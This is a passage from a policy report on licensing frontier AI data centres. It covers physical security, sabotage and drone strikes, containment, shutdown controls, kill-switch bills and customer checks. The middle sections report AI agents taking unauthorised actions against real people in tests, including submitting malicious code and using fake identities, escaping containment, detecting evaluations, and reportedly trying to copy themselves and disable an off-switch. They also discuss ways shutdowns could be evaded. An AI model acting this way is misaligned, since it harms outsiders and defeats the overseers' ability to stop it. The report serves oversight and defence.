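The published cost evidence comes from secure offices. Fisher says a room that meets ICD 705 costs several times as much as a normal office. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, warn that adding shielding to an existing room may cost more than rebuilding it, because the shield has to be part of the structure. They estimate that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* estimates 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation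 together.

Delay could cost a data centre operator more than the extra construction needed for security. If secure construction added 20% to the $15 billion that investors raised for eight buildings at Abilene, the extra cost would be $3 billion. Oracle would lose about that much in under four months if its chips there stood idle. An operator could avoid most of the cost of delay by building the secure rooms from the start and having them accredited before the chips arrived. GCSB (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, advises installing good cabling at the start because replacing it later is slow and very expensive.

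The US rules are also changing. In May 2026 the government withdrew a requirement for contractors to plan upgrades to their secure rooms. Many had been working to complete those upgrades by 2028. Cushman & Wakefield expects a revised standard and warns that existing rooms may have to meet it. If a licence referred to the latest version of ICD 705, a change meant for intelligence offices could force an operator to rebuild a data hall.

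A test site may give regulators better evidence than office budgets do. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from 2026, describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI developers that year and to develop a version of the physical rules for AI, called "AI705".

### Privacy and employment

Many people would object to telling a private employer about their debts, relatives and foreign friends. An employer could misuse the answers in a dispute over pay or a union. The completed vetting forms would also be valuable to spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A separate vetting body could reduce both dangers by holding the forms and telling the employer only whether the person had passed. The employer would still see the results of its own monitoring at work.

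Monitoring will also flag innocent people. Suppose a hypothetical site has 2,000 staff, 2 of whom work for a foreign service, and the monitoring flags both of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 22 people, 20 of them innocent. Dismissing everyone flagged would be very unfair. The system is easier to defend if a flag leads to a short suspension of access on full pay, a human investigation and a right of appeal.

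Rules about foreign staff would affect developers most. Just Security reports that Trump administration officials suggested barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, and that industry resistance kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. A ban would be simple to enforce, but it would exclude many loyal researchers and still admit citizens bribed by a foreign intelligence service. Checking each person individually is fairer but difficult, because an American employer may have no reliable way to check records in another country, and Thiergart has not yet worked out what would count as an equivalent check.

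A developer could keep researchers who fail the vetting, or whose records nobody can check, by giving them work outside the red zones. But they would lose access to the most important models, which could damage a career almost as much as dismissal. The restrictions on SenL-5 staff after they leave are also a problem in California, which generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A developer there could forbid a former custodian to reveal secrets but could not stop them from working for a rival.

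## Keeping power, cooling and operations running under attack

An attacker who cannot get past the guards may still be able to shut down the data centre. The accelerators need electricity, as well as pumps and chillers to remove their heat. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors or outside the red zones. A saboteur could damage this equipment, break into the operational technology that controls it, or cut the site off from the grid. The defences around the weights do little to prevent these attacks, because none of them requires access to a model.

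### Control systems

In a typical cooling system, sensors measure temperature and flow, and small industrial computers called controllers use the readings to run pumps and open valves. An intruder in the control network could send harmful commands, or falsify the readings so that staff see nothing wrong.

Software that links power and cooling equipment to the computing systems could give attackers a way in. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes programs that predict how AI work will affect each rack's power use and automatically set power budgets for servers. Suppliers can also be a weak point. In 2024, criminals used ransomware against Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres, and accessed its financial records. According to Lee, the attack also affected the power and operations of a data centre.

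Staff would have very little time to react to a cooling failure. Suppose the pipes of a 50-megawatt hall hold 100 cubic metres of water (an invented figure) and the chillers stop:

100 cubic metres × 4.19 million joules per cubic metre per °C ÷ 50 million watts ≈ 8 seconds per °C

The water would warm by 20°C in under three minutes. Modern chips slow down or switch off before they burn out, so the likely result is an outage rather than widespread damage to the accelerators.

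The main defence is to keep the control network separate from the office network and from anything a tenant can reach. A one-way link can pass temperature readings to the management software without letting commands back in. If each hall has its own controllers, an intruder in one hall cannot stop the others. The manufacturer's remote access should stay off until someone on site turns it on for a particular repair.

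Staff also need valves and switches they can work by hand when the controllers fail. Someone who knows how to use them has to be on site at night, because three minutes is too short to call anyone in. A simple heat-operated switch that turns off the servers would act faster than a person, and an intruder could not override it from a keyboard.

Most large sites already have spare pumps and chillers. Lee describes a four-tier classification from the Telecommunications Industry Association, in which Tier 4 sites are the most resilient. But spare equipment bought to cope with breakdowns may be useless against an attacker. Two pumps rarely break on the same day, but if they share a controller, one false command can stop both. However many pumps a site has, its licence should require backup cooling that works without the main control system. The operator should also keep spares of parts that take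 a long time to replace, such as large transformers, and store them well away from the ones in use.

### The Singapore outage of October 2023

Singapore's new law aims to prevent a repeat of an earlier data centre failure. NTU's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep* reports that Equinix, which managed the data centre, attributed the failure to a contractor's error. The error produced an incorrect signal that closed valves on the chilled-water tanks. An intruder in the control network might have been able to send the same signal deliberately.

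Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023) reproduces the government's account of the disruption on 14 October. The data hall overheated, and the computers of DBS and Citibank shut down mid-afternoon. Both banks tried to switch to their backup data centres, but DBS had misconfigured its network and Citibank had connection problems, so neither recovered fully until the early hours of the next day. About 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed.

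Both banks had tested their recovery plans every year without finding these faults. A licence should therefore require more realistic tests, in which the operator cuts the chilled water or mains supply to one hall without telling the recovery team when. This would occasionally cause a small outage, but it would be better to discover a misconfigured network in one hall on a chosen day than across the whole site during an attack.

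At the time of the outage, Singapore's financial regulator required banks to restore critical systems within four hours but had no oversight of data centres. According to Mondo Visione, it expected the banks to put its requirements into their contracts. The regulator could punish the banks for the outage, but not the data centre company whose valves had closed. A health regulator would have the same difficulty if hospitals came to depend on an AI model in someone else's data centre. The new security licence will place continuity duties directly on data centre operators.

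### The grid connection

A gigawatt site gets its power through a few high-voltage lines and substations, which are impossible to hide and often belong to the electricity company. The operator cannot guard equipment it does not own, but it can ask for two connections along different routes and install batteries and generators.

It would be very hard to run a whole frontier site on diesel. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so New Carlisle's computers alone would need about 6 million litres a day, or more than 150 tanker lorries. A site that only trains models does not need to run entirely on diesel. Batteries can keep the accelerators running for the few minutes it takes to save a checkpoint, and the accelerators can then sit idle until grid power returns. The idle time is expensive, but the companies involved bear the loss, so the law can let them decide how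 much backup to buy.

The doors, alarms, cameras and logs need to keep working during a power cut, because thieves could take advantage of one. If these systems drew 500 kilowatts (an invented figure), generators could run them on 3,000 litres of diesel a day. A licence could reasonably require several days' supply of fuel. It could also require backup power for longer for computers that run services the public depends on.

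An attack on the site could also harm the grid. New Carlisle can draw more power than San Diego uses on average, so if an intruder shut the whole site down at once, the grid would have a city's worth of surplus electricity. Hardware that limits how fast the site's demand can change would reduce this danger.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon as saying that the fire department shut off the mains power and the generators. Amazon later said that drones had hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and water from the firefighting caused further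 damage. TechCentral cites a Reuters report that this was the first time military action had disrupted a major US technology company's data centre.

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) says the zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, and that data centres can take over one another's work. This works well if one building burns down. But the attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that this caused standard multi-zone recovery plans to fail.

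In Bahrain, the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some by using backups. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain was more than its system of spare capacity could withstand.

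Bahrain is only about 50 kilometres long, so spreading copies of a model around the country could not have put them out of range. A developer that wants its model to survive a war needs a copy much further away. An encrypted drive in a vault would do, with the key kept elsewhere. But each copy gives thieves another target, so the vault would need as much protection as the data centre.

A strike also weakens the defences against theft. Firefighters cannot wait for a vetted escort, alarms may not work, and drives may be lying in the rubble. The operator should encrypt all stored data, as it would even without this risk, and decide in advance who will guard the damaged site.

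Six people told Reuters that the UAE authorities were revising plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September. They expected a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground, with blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, drone and missile interceptors, and jamming equipment. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

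Dispersal makes it harder to destroy everything at once, but each new site needs its own guards, vetted staff and shielded rooms. The SL5 standard also requires a weight enclave to be in a single facility, so a developer could not spread an ordinary training run across the network. Dispersal therefore suits inference much better than training.

### The design-basis threat

No operator can prepare for every possible attack, so the law has to specify which attacks operators must withstand. Nuclear regulators call this specification the design-basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, defines it in *Design-basis threat (DBT)* as a description of the type, make-up and capabilities of an attacker that the site's security must be able to defeat.

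The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) revised the rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The revised rule required plants to prepare for several groups of attackers who were willing to die, had help from an insider, and might use cyber attacks or bombs in vehicles and boats. The Commission based the size of the attacking force partly on an analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks. It limited the threat to what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against, rather than the worst imaginable case, and checked plants' defences by staging mock attacks.

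The rule is public, but the exact numbers and weapons are in secret guidance, which the Commission can update without changing the rule. Critics called this secret rulemaking. An AI regulator would probably have to do the same, since a published list of the attacks a site can survive would help attackers choose a stronger one. It would then have to make sure each operator had someone cleared to read the guidance.

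The Commission has separate design-basis threats for sabotage and theft. Power reactors have to protect only against sabotage, because spent fuel is so large, hot and radioactive that thieves are unlikely to want it. An AI training site would have almost the reverse priorities, because its model weights fit on a few drives and wrecking a training hall would release nothing that could poison people nearby. The theft threat for such a site should therefore be very demanding, but the sabotage threat could be milder unless outsiders depend on the site's services.

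### Where the operator's duty ends

Air attack was the most controversial part of the nuclear rule. In about 820 of the 919 public comments, people asked the Commission to consider shields made of steel beams and cables, or similar barriers, around reactors. The Commission refused. It argued that active defence against aircraft was a job for the armed forces, because it would require military weapons and someone would have to identify a hostile plane, get permission to fire and consider what the wreckage might hit.

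The plants still had to limit the damage. A 2002 order required them to plan how to keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool after a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. Inspectors then found significant differences between the plants' plans, so the Commission had to issue more detailed guidance. An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by stating from the start what must survive a strike.

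An older nuclear rule would be a bad model for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* exempts applicants from designing their plants to withstand such attacks. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the exemption in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A similar exemption for AI data centres could excuse operators from defending against foreign intelligence services, the most dangerous thieves of model weights. Dividing responsibility by the method of attack makes more sense. An operator should have to resist a foreign state's hackers up to the security level in its licence, but should not have to defend against that state's missiles.

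Data centre operators can only partly defend against small drones. Anyone can buy one, and a saboteur could use it to damage a transformer from outside the fence. Private companies in the United States generally may not shoot down or jam drones, so requiring operators to do so would be pointless. A licence could instead require them to put mesh over exposed equipment, leave space between transformers and install detectors that alert the police. The authorities would remain responsible for interception.

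The government is responsible for air defence, and if the armed forces protect a site for free, its owner has less reason to build somewhere safer. Part of the UAE project is near an air base that hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. A licensing authority could refuse such a location, or approve it only if the operator paid towards the extra defences. It should at least consult the armed forces before construction starts.

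Several commenters asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a clear boundary between the duties of plants and those of the government. The commission replied that fixed boundaries were neither possible nor desirable, and that both should plan together and use whatever resources they had. That approach is right for responding to an attack, since guards should not stop helping when an attacker is too strong for them. But investors and engineers need to know what to build. A licence can specify the walls, spares and backups required while leaving the emergency plan more flexible.

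### Harder to disrupt and harder to stop

Most of these measures also make it harder to stop a model on purpose. In the UAE, shutting off the mains would not have cut power to the burning building, because it had generators. Mike Chapple, an information technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that other data centres usually take over seamlessly when one fails. An official who ordered a dangerous model shut down in one building might therefore find it running in another a few minutes later. Training software restarts from the latest checkpoint after a failure, and might do the same after a deliberate shutdown.

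Removing the backups would make the model easier to stop, but also every other service in the building. An easily accessible stop button has a similar drawback, because an attacker could use it to stop the model without sabotaging the cooling. Stop orders therefore need strong authentication, and the controls that carry them out need as much protection as the model weights.

The conflict becomes more manageable if the licence says separately what each system must do in an emergency and after a stop order. The accelerators would need different electrical circuits from the security systems, so that staff could cut every source of power to the accelerators without unlocking the doors or losing the logs. The conditions might look like this:

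| System | After a power failure or attack | After a valid stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, alarms, cameras and logs | Keep running on backup power for several days | Keep running |
| Accelerators training a model | Save a checkpoint and shut down | Shut down and do not restart without permission |
| Accelerators running a public service | Switch to backup power or a spare site | Stop the model at every site; start an approved substitute if there is one |
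| Spare copies of the weights | Stay encrypted until the operator needs them | Stay encrypted; nobody may load them |
| The site's total power demand | Return in stages | Fall in stages agreed with the grid operator, unless the danger is too urgent |

Every spare site would need a licence for the class of model it might receive. Otherwise an attacker could sabotage a well-protected site to force the model into a weaker one. The operator would also need an up-to-date list of every place the model could start, because a stop order that missed one would fail.

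If a site lost contact with the people who issue stop orders and then restarted its models automatically, someone could evade an order by cutting a cable. But making the site wait for confirmation that no order was in force would make it easy to cause an outage the same way. The licence could require the most capable class of model to stay off until the site had that confirmation, and let weaker models restart at once.

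A dangerous model that hospitals depend on would still be a difficult case. The operator could keep an older, safer model ready to replace it, and the hospitals could practise working with the older model or without any model.

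## Containing models and shutting them down

An operator can obey an order to stop a model only if the model is still in the operator's data centre. A licence could therefore require operators to be able to contain models as well as shut them down. Containment limits which systems, networks and credentials (the passwords and keys that let a program act on another system) a running model can reach. Shutdown stops a job, a model, a cluster or a whole site within a stated time.

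Suppose a developer asks a model to speed up some training software. Under good containment, the model gets a copy of the code, a few accelerators and a password that expires that evening. It cannot reach the internet, the weights or the system that assigns chips to jobs. If it starts doing something else, the operator must be able to stop the job without the model's cooperation.

Strict containment gives the operator more time to act. The one-terabyte model in the earlier examples could leave over a 1-gigabit connection in 33 minutes after compression, so a shutdown that takes an hour would come too late. Over a 32-kilobit connection, less than 0.01% of the compressed weights would get out in that hour, but there would still be enough time to send out a working cyberattack.

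### What defences against outsiders leave out

Besides its defences against spies, the SL5 standard has one rule for models in operation, which requires experiments run by AI models to take place in confined environments outside the weight enclaves (Thiergart). But version 0.1 leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later revisions, so it sets no deadline for stopping a misaligned model.

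A running model has an insider's access, with a valid login and approved software. An agent that manages a cluster may also need permission to start and stop other jobs. Vetting, mantraps and guards who arrive within five minutes do not prevent a model from misusing this access.

### The test incident of July 2026

In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

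The agents did not have to break out, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. Both were common practice. A local copy of the tools would probably have been enough, without letting an agent send anything to a stranger.

AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in simulation to find out what would have stopped the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would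 harm a real person. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they gave the same answer.

Mythos 5 may be an unusually bad case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked in the AISI replays, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being evaluated.

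For licensing purposes, containment should include only limits that other systems enforce regardless of what the model does, not instructions to the model. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise call for test environments in which a model could not cause harm even if it tried.

The incident was one of several in 2026, with different causes. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Anthropic found four incidents in which its model was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was actually online. An inspector should therefore try to reach the internet from the test machines instead of relying on a description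 of the network.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI has since tried to cut its models off from the internet during training. On 20 September 2026 a model in training reached the web through a misconfigured server, and OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company had already reduced outside connections after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI set to look for ways out found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services.

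OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages. The company says most evaluations don't need the live internet either, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But complete isolation is not yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing still depend on outside connections.

A model can escape through the monitoring services meant to catch it. To prevent this, an operator could run those services inside the building or send logs out over a one-way link. A licence could ban all other outside connections by default, and require each exception to have an expiry date and a named person to justify it. Similarly, AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in its own tests.

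The same rule would be unworkable for a public service whose customers pay for agents that book flights or answer email. The operator could instead limit each agent to the sites and accounts its task requires. This is much weaker containment, so the service needs closer monitoring and a faster shutdown.

### Stopping a model in stages

Different companies may control different parts of a shutdown. The table assumes that Crusoe runs the buildings at Abilene, and the deadlines in the table are only illustrations.

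| What stops | Who could stop it at Abilene | Who else is affected | Possible deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job | OpenAI | Nobody outside the project | 1 minute |
| Every copy of a model | OpenAI, with help from other sites | All the model's users | 10 minutes |
| A cluster | Oracle | Everyone with work on those accelerators | 15 minutes |
| A whole site | Crusoe | Every tenant | 30 minutes |

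A deadline for the shutdown itself covers only part of the danger:

time exposed = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

AISI terminated all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring did not catch them until 28 July. Live monitoring might have stopped them days sooner, while an instant shutdown after the alert would have saved an hour at most. A licence should therefore set a time limit for detection as well as for shutdown, and require the detection limit to be tested with staged incidents.

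The technician on duty should be able to stop a single job immediately, without anyone's approval. Larger stops affect other customers, so they should require a second person's approval unless the danger is immediate. False alarms cost relatively little. On the earlier figures for Oracle's chips at Abilene, idling all of them for an hour wastes about $1.1 million. One such false alarm a week would cost around $60 million a year, or 0.6% of the chips' value in use, plus the time it takes to restart. Stopping a public service is different because much of the loss falls on its users.

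It usually makes sense to cut outside connections and revoke credentials before stopping the computation. This protects outsiders within seconds and preserves the contents of the machines' memory, which investigators may need and a power cut would erase. If the model may have taken over the network controls, staff should cut the power immediately, even though this erases the evidence in memory.

Stopping the run does not undo what the model has already done. One agent in the AISI tests left behind accounts and instructions, and later agents found and used them. Staff therefore have to cancel every account and key the model had, and search for any others it created. AISI needed help from the software platform GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

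Investigators need the model's saved checkpoints, but only they should be able to open them, and only on an isolated machine. If the problem developed during training, older checkpoints may share it, so the developer has to test progressively older ones until it finds one that is safe. Every other site that holds a copy should confirm that it has complied with the stop order. A national regulator cannot order a foreign site to do this, so the developer's contract with that site would have to require it.

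**Drills.** A useful drill measures the time from the first warning sign to a confirmed stop. The operator could run a harmless program that imitates a misbehaving agent, without telling the night shift, and check that stopping it doesn't disrupt neighbouring tenants' work. OpenAI's search for ways out of containment was in effect a drill, and it used hundreds of billions of tokens.

A drill with a real frontier model is harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often. If a model like this stops when told to in a drill, that may reveal little about what it would do in an emergency. Drills should therefore test whether equipment and staff can stop a model even if it does not cooperate.

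OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after its incident. If the pause had idled every chip at Abilene, it would have wasted about $300 million, so a company in this position has a strong reason to restart early. OpenAI plans to keep the training offline until better safeguards justify more access, but has not said what those safeguards would be.

AISI made a clearer commitment when it paused its most dangerous tests, promising three changes before it resumed them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then made the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and resumed most of its work. A licence could require the operator and developer to do the same. Soon after a serious stop, they would publish their conditions for restarting,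 and the regulator would check that they had met them.

### California's SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

California came close to requiring shutdown controls in 2024. A state bill, SB 1047, would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run and of every copy and modified version they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

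The bill placed a separate duty on companies that ran computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is equivalent to between 25,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the type of arithmetic, and is a thousand times the threshold in ControlAI's proposed licence. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to identify the customer, keep records and be able to "promptly" shut down everything the customer was running. The bill did not define "promptly", so a company could have argued that it meant minutes or days.

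Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. California's later law, SB 53, concentrates on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and includes no shutdown requirement and no requirements for computing clusters. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing certain "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to stop them, but that rule covers the design of those products rather than data centres.

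In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would revive SB 1047's duty on developers. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would also have to report incidents and preserve evidence, and the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, depending on the incident's severity. The office lists no equivalent of SB 1047's duty on cluster operators, which is the part of that bill closest to a facility licence. Unless Congress passes the Act before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

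The Next Web reports that the government could intervene if a model resisted a shutdown, killed at least 10 people, caused $100 million in damage or pursued a goal its developers did not intend. Read literally, the last condition could cover a coding assistant that rewrites a file without being asked, so a regulator would need to define how serious the behaviour must be.

A developer could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order to use one. But a shutdown at Abilene would idle chips worth about $27 million a day. A developer that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine, which is a good reason to give someone else the means to cut the power.

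The bill exempts adversarial tests in controlled conditions. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026), though the sponsors later cited the breach in support of the bill. Both that breach and the AISI incident began as tests. The exemption presumably ends when a model escapes, but the developer needs a working shutdown switch by then, so the duty to have one should also apply to tests.

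### Off-switches built into chips

All these controls need someone at the site to carry out an order. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes accelerators that stop by themselves unless they keep receiving permission. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would handle some minor but essential task, such as routing data. They would work as follows:

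1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and refuses to do its task.
2. Each block generates a random number, which the chip sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a permission that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

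Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old permission. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat the work on thousands of chips. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

The complete system exists only as a design. Engineers have built compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but Petrie reports no prototype that combines them in an accelerator. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives on-chip controls its lowest rating for readiness, meaning that not even functional prototypes exist, and gives data-centre controls its highest. New chips take years to design and make, and replacing old ones takes longer. Petrie's earlier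 proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would use firmware instead and might work on existing chips such as the H100 within a year, but it would be easier to defeat by physical attack.

At a licensed site with a cooperative operator, a main power switch would stop a model faster than Petrie's design. If permissions lasted a day, a dangerous model could keep running for up to a day after the regulator decided to stop it. Petrie's design is more useful when someone has smuggled the chips to an unknown location, or when the operator refuses an order. It would also make restarts safer, because every chip would need fresh permission after losing power. But a brief power cut could become a long outage if the authoriser were slow to respond.

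The permissions would also conflict with the limit on outbound data. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per request. For a site with 100,000 accelerators:

100,000 × 80,000 bits = 8 billion bits

The 32-kilobit connection in the earlier examples would need almost three days to send that. A faster connection could let a thief send out encrypted weights in place of the random numbers, since the two look alike. A thief who could replace a full set of requests every day would have the whole compressed example model in 250 days. The regulator could keep a signing device in the building to avoid sending the numbers out, but then anyone who seized the building would have the device too.

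The switch also acts on chips, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Petrie suggests that later versions could allow only particular weights or approved jobs to run, which would be much more useful to a regulator but much harder to build.

### Who should hold the switch

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is on site and can cut the power | Knows little about the model and may lose a customer |
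| Developer | Understands the model and can stop it alone | Loses most from a stop, and may have lost control |
| Regulator | Can order every domestic site to stop | Is slower, and may act for political reasons |

Giving the switch to a single holder makes it clear who is responsible, but each of the three has an obvious way to fail. An attacker who could restart a dangerous model would also be worse than one who could only cause an outage. A licence should therefore let any of the three order a stop but require all three to agree before a restart. If each independently has a 1% chance a year of losing its controls to an attacker, the annual chance that an attacker can order a stop is about 3%, while the chance that one can authorise a restart is one in a million.

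In Petrie's design, the public key is part of the chip's circuit, so no update could make existing chips reject permissions signed with a stolen secret key. If someone destroyed every copy of the secret key, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign permissions.

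Barnett and colleagues consider a model fairly straightforward to shut down while it is confined to data centres, but perhaps impossible once it has spread to personal computers. Semafor reports that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off-switch. Shutdown controls should therefore run on separate equipment that no model can log in to, and containment must already be working before a shutdown is needed.

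TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that the federal bill would leave businesses with little protection if a model they relied on suddenly stopped. If the danger doesn't require a full shutdown, slowing the model or blocking only its dangerous uses would do less harm. A licence could also require developers to warn customers, such as hospitals, in advance that a model might be stopped.

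The US government has already stopped models without a power designed for that purpose. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, which forced the company to suspend access. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lieu's office called this an awkward use of an export law. A government that wanted to punish a company for its politics could presumably repurpose an existing law in the same way, so refusing to create an explicit power does not remove the risk of abuse.

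An explicit power can at least have limits. A shutdown order could name the model and the danger, and lapse after 72 hours unless a court extended it. The court would also need a say over restarts, because otherwise a regulator could keep a company's model switched off indefinitely by never approving its return.

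## Recording and checking what the computers are used for

A shutdown order achieves little unless somebody knows which machines are running the model and who is using them. A licence could therefore give the operator three duties, each harder than the last. The first is to find out who its customers are, who owns them and what they want the computers for. The second is to keep records of large workloads, such as how many accelerators a tenant used and for how long. The third is workload verification, which means proving to a regulator that the workloads a tenant declared are the ones that ran.

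For example, a company might rent 10,000 accelerators and declare that it will run a shopping chatbot. An identity check can show that the company exists and who controls it, and usage records can show that it kept all the accelerators busy day and night, but only verification can show whether it was running the chatbot or training a new model.

### Knowing the customer

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) set out a detailed scheme for bank-style identity checks on cloud customers, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. The checks would apply only to customers who used about as much computation as it took to train the largest models of the time. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and identity documents for everyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It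 would check these against government registries and ask for a broad description of the project. It would also report high-risk customers, such as those whose source of money was unclear.

Few customers would reach that level by accident. Someone who wants thousands of accelerators normally has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can ask questions then. For customers who buy more over time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

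Banks' experience suggests that such duties need enforcement. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties for the first decade or so, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Criminals still hide behind shell companies, and a group with stolen model weights could do the same.

The US government has tried to introduce identity checks for cloud customers but does not appear to have finalised them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers. President Biden extended the plan in October 2023 to foreign resellers and to foreigners who train large AI models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The department proposed a rule in January 2024. Another law firm, Blank Rome, writes that the rule would also let the department restrict some foreigners' access to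 US cloud services. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after the government rescinded Biden's order.

Even if the rule took effect, it would cover only foreign customers. A licence could also cover domestic customers, which matters because a criminal group can register a company in the country where it wants to rent computers.

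### What an operator can see without reading a tenant's data

A cloud provider knows how many accelerators a customer has rented, of what type and for how long, because it charges for them. Heim and colleagues consider these details very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. Providers also record power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some record how busy each chip is.

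Records of accelerator use and network traffic are often enough to recognise a frontier training run. Such a run uses tens of thousands of accelerators steadily for weeks. The accelerators exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little traffic to the internet. A public chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with the outside world all day, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

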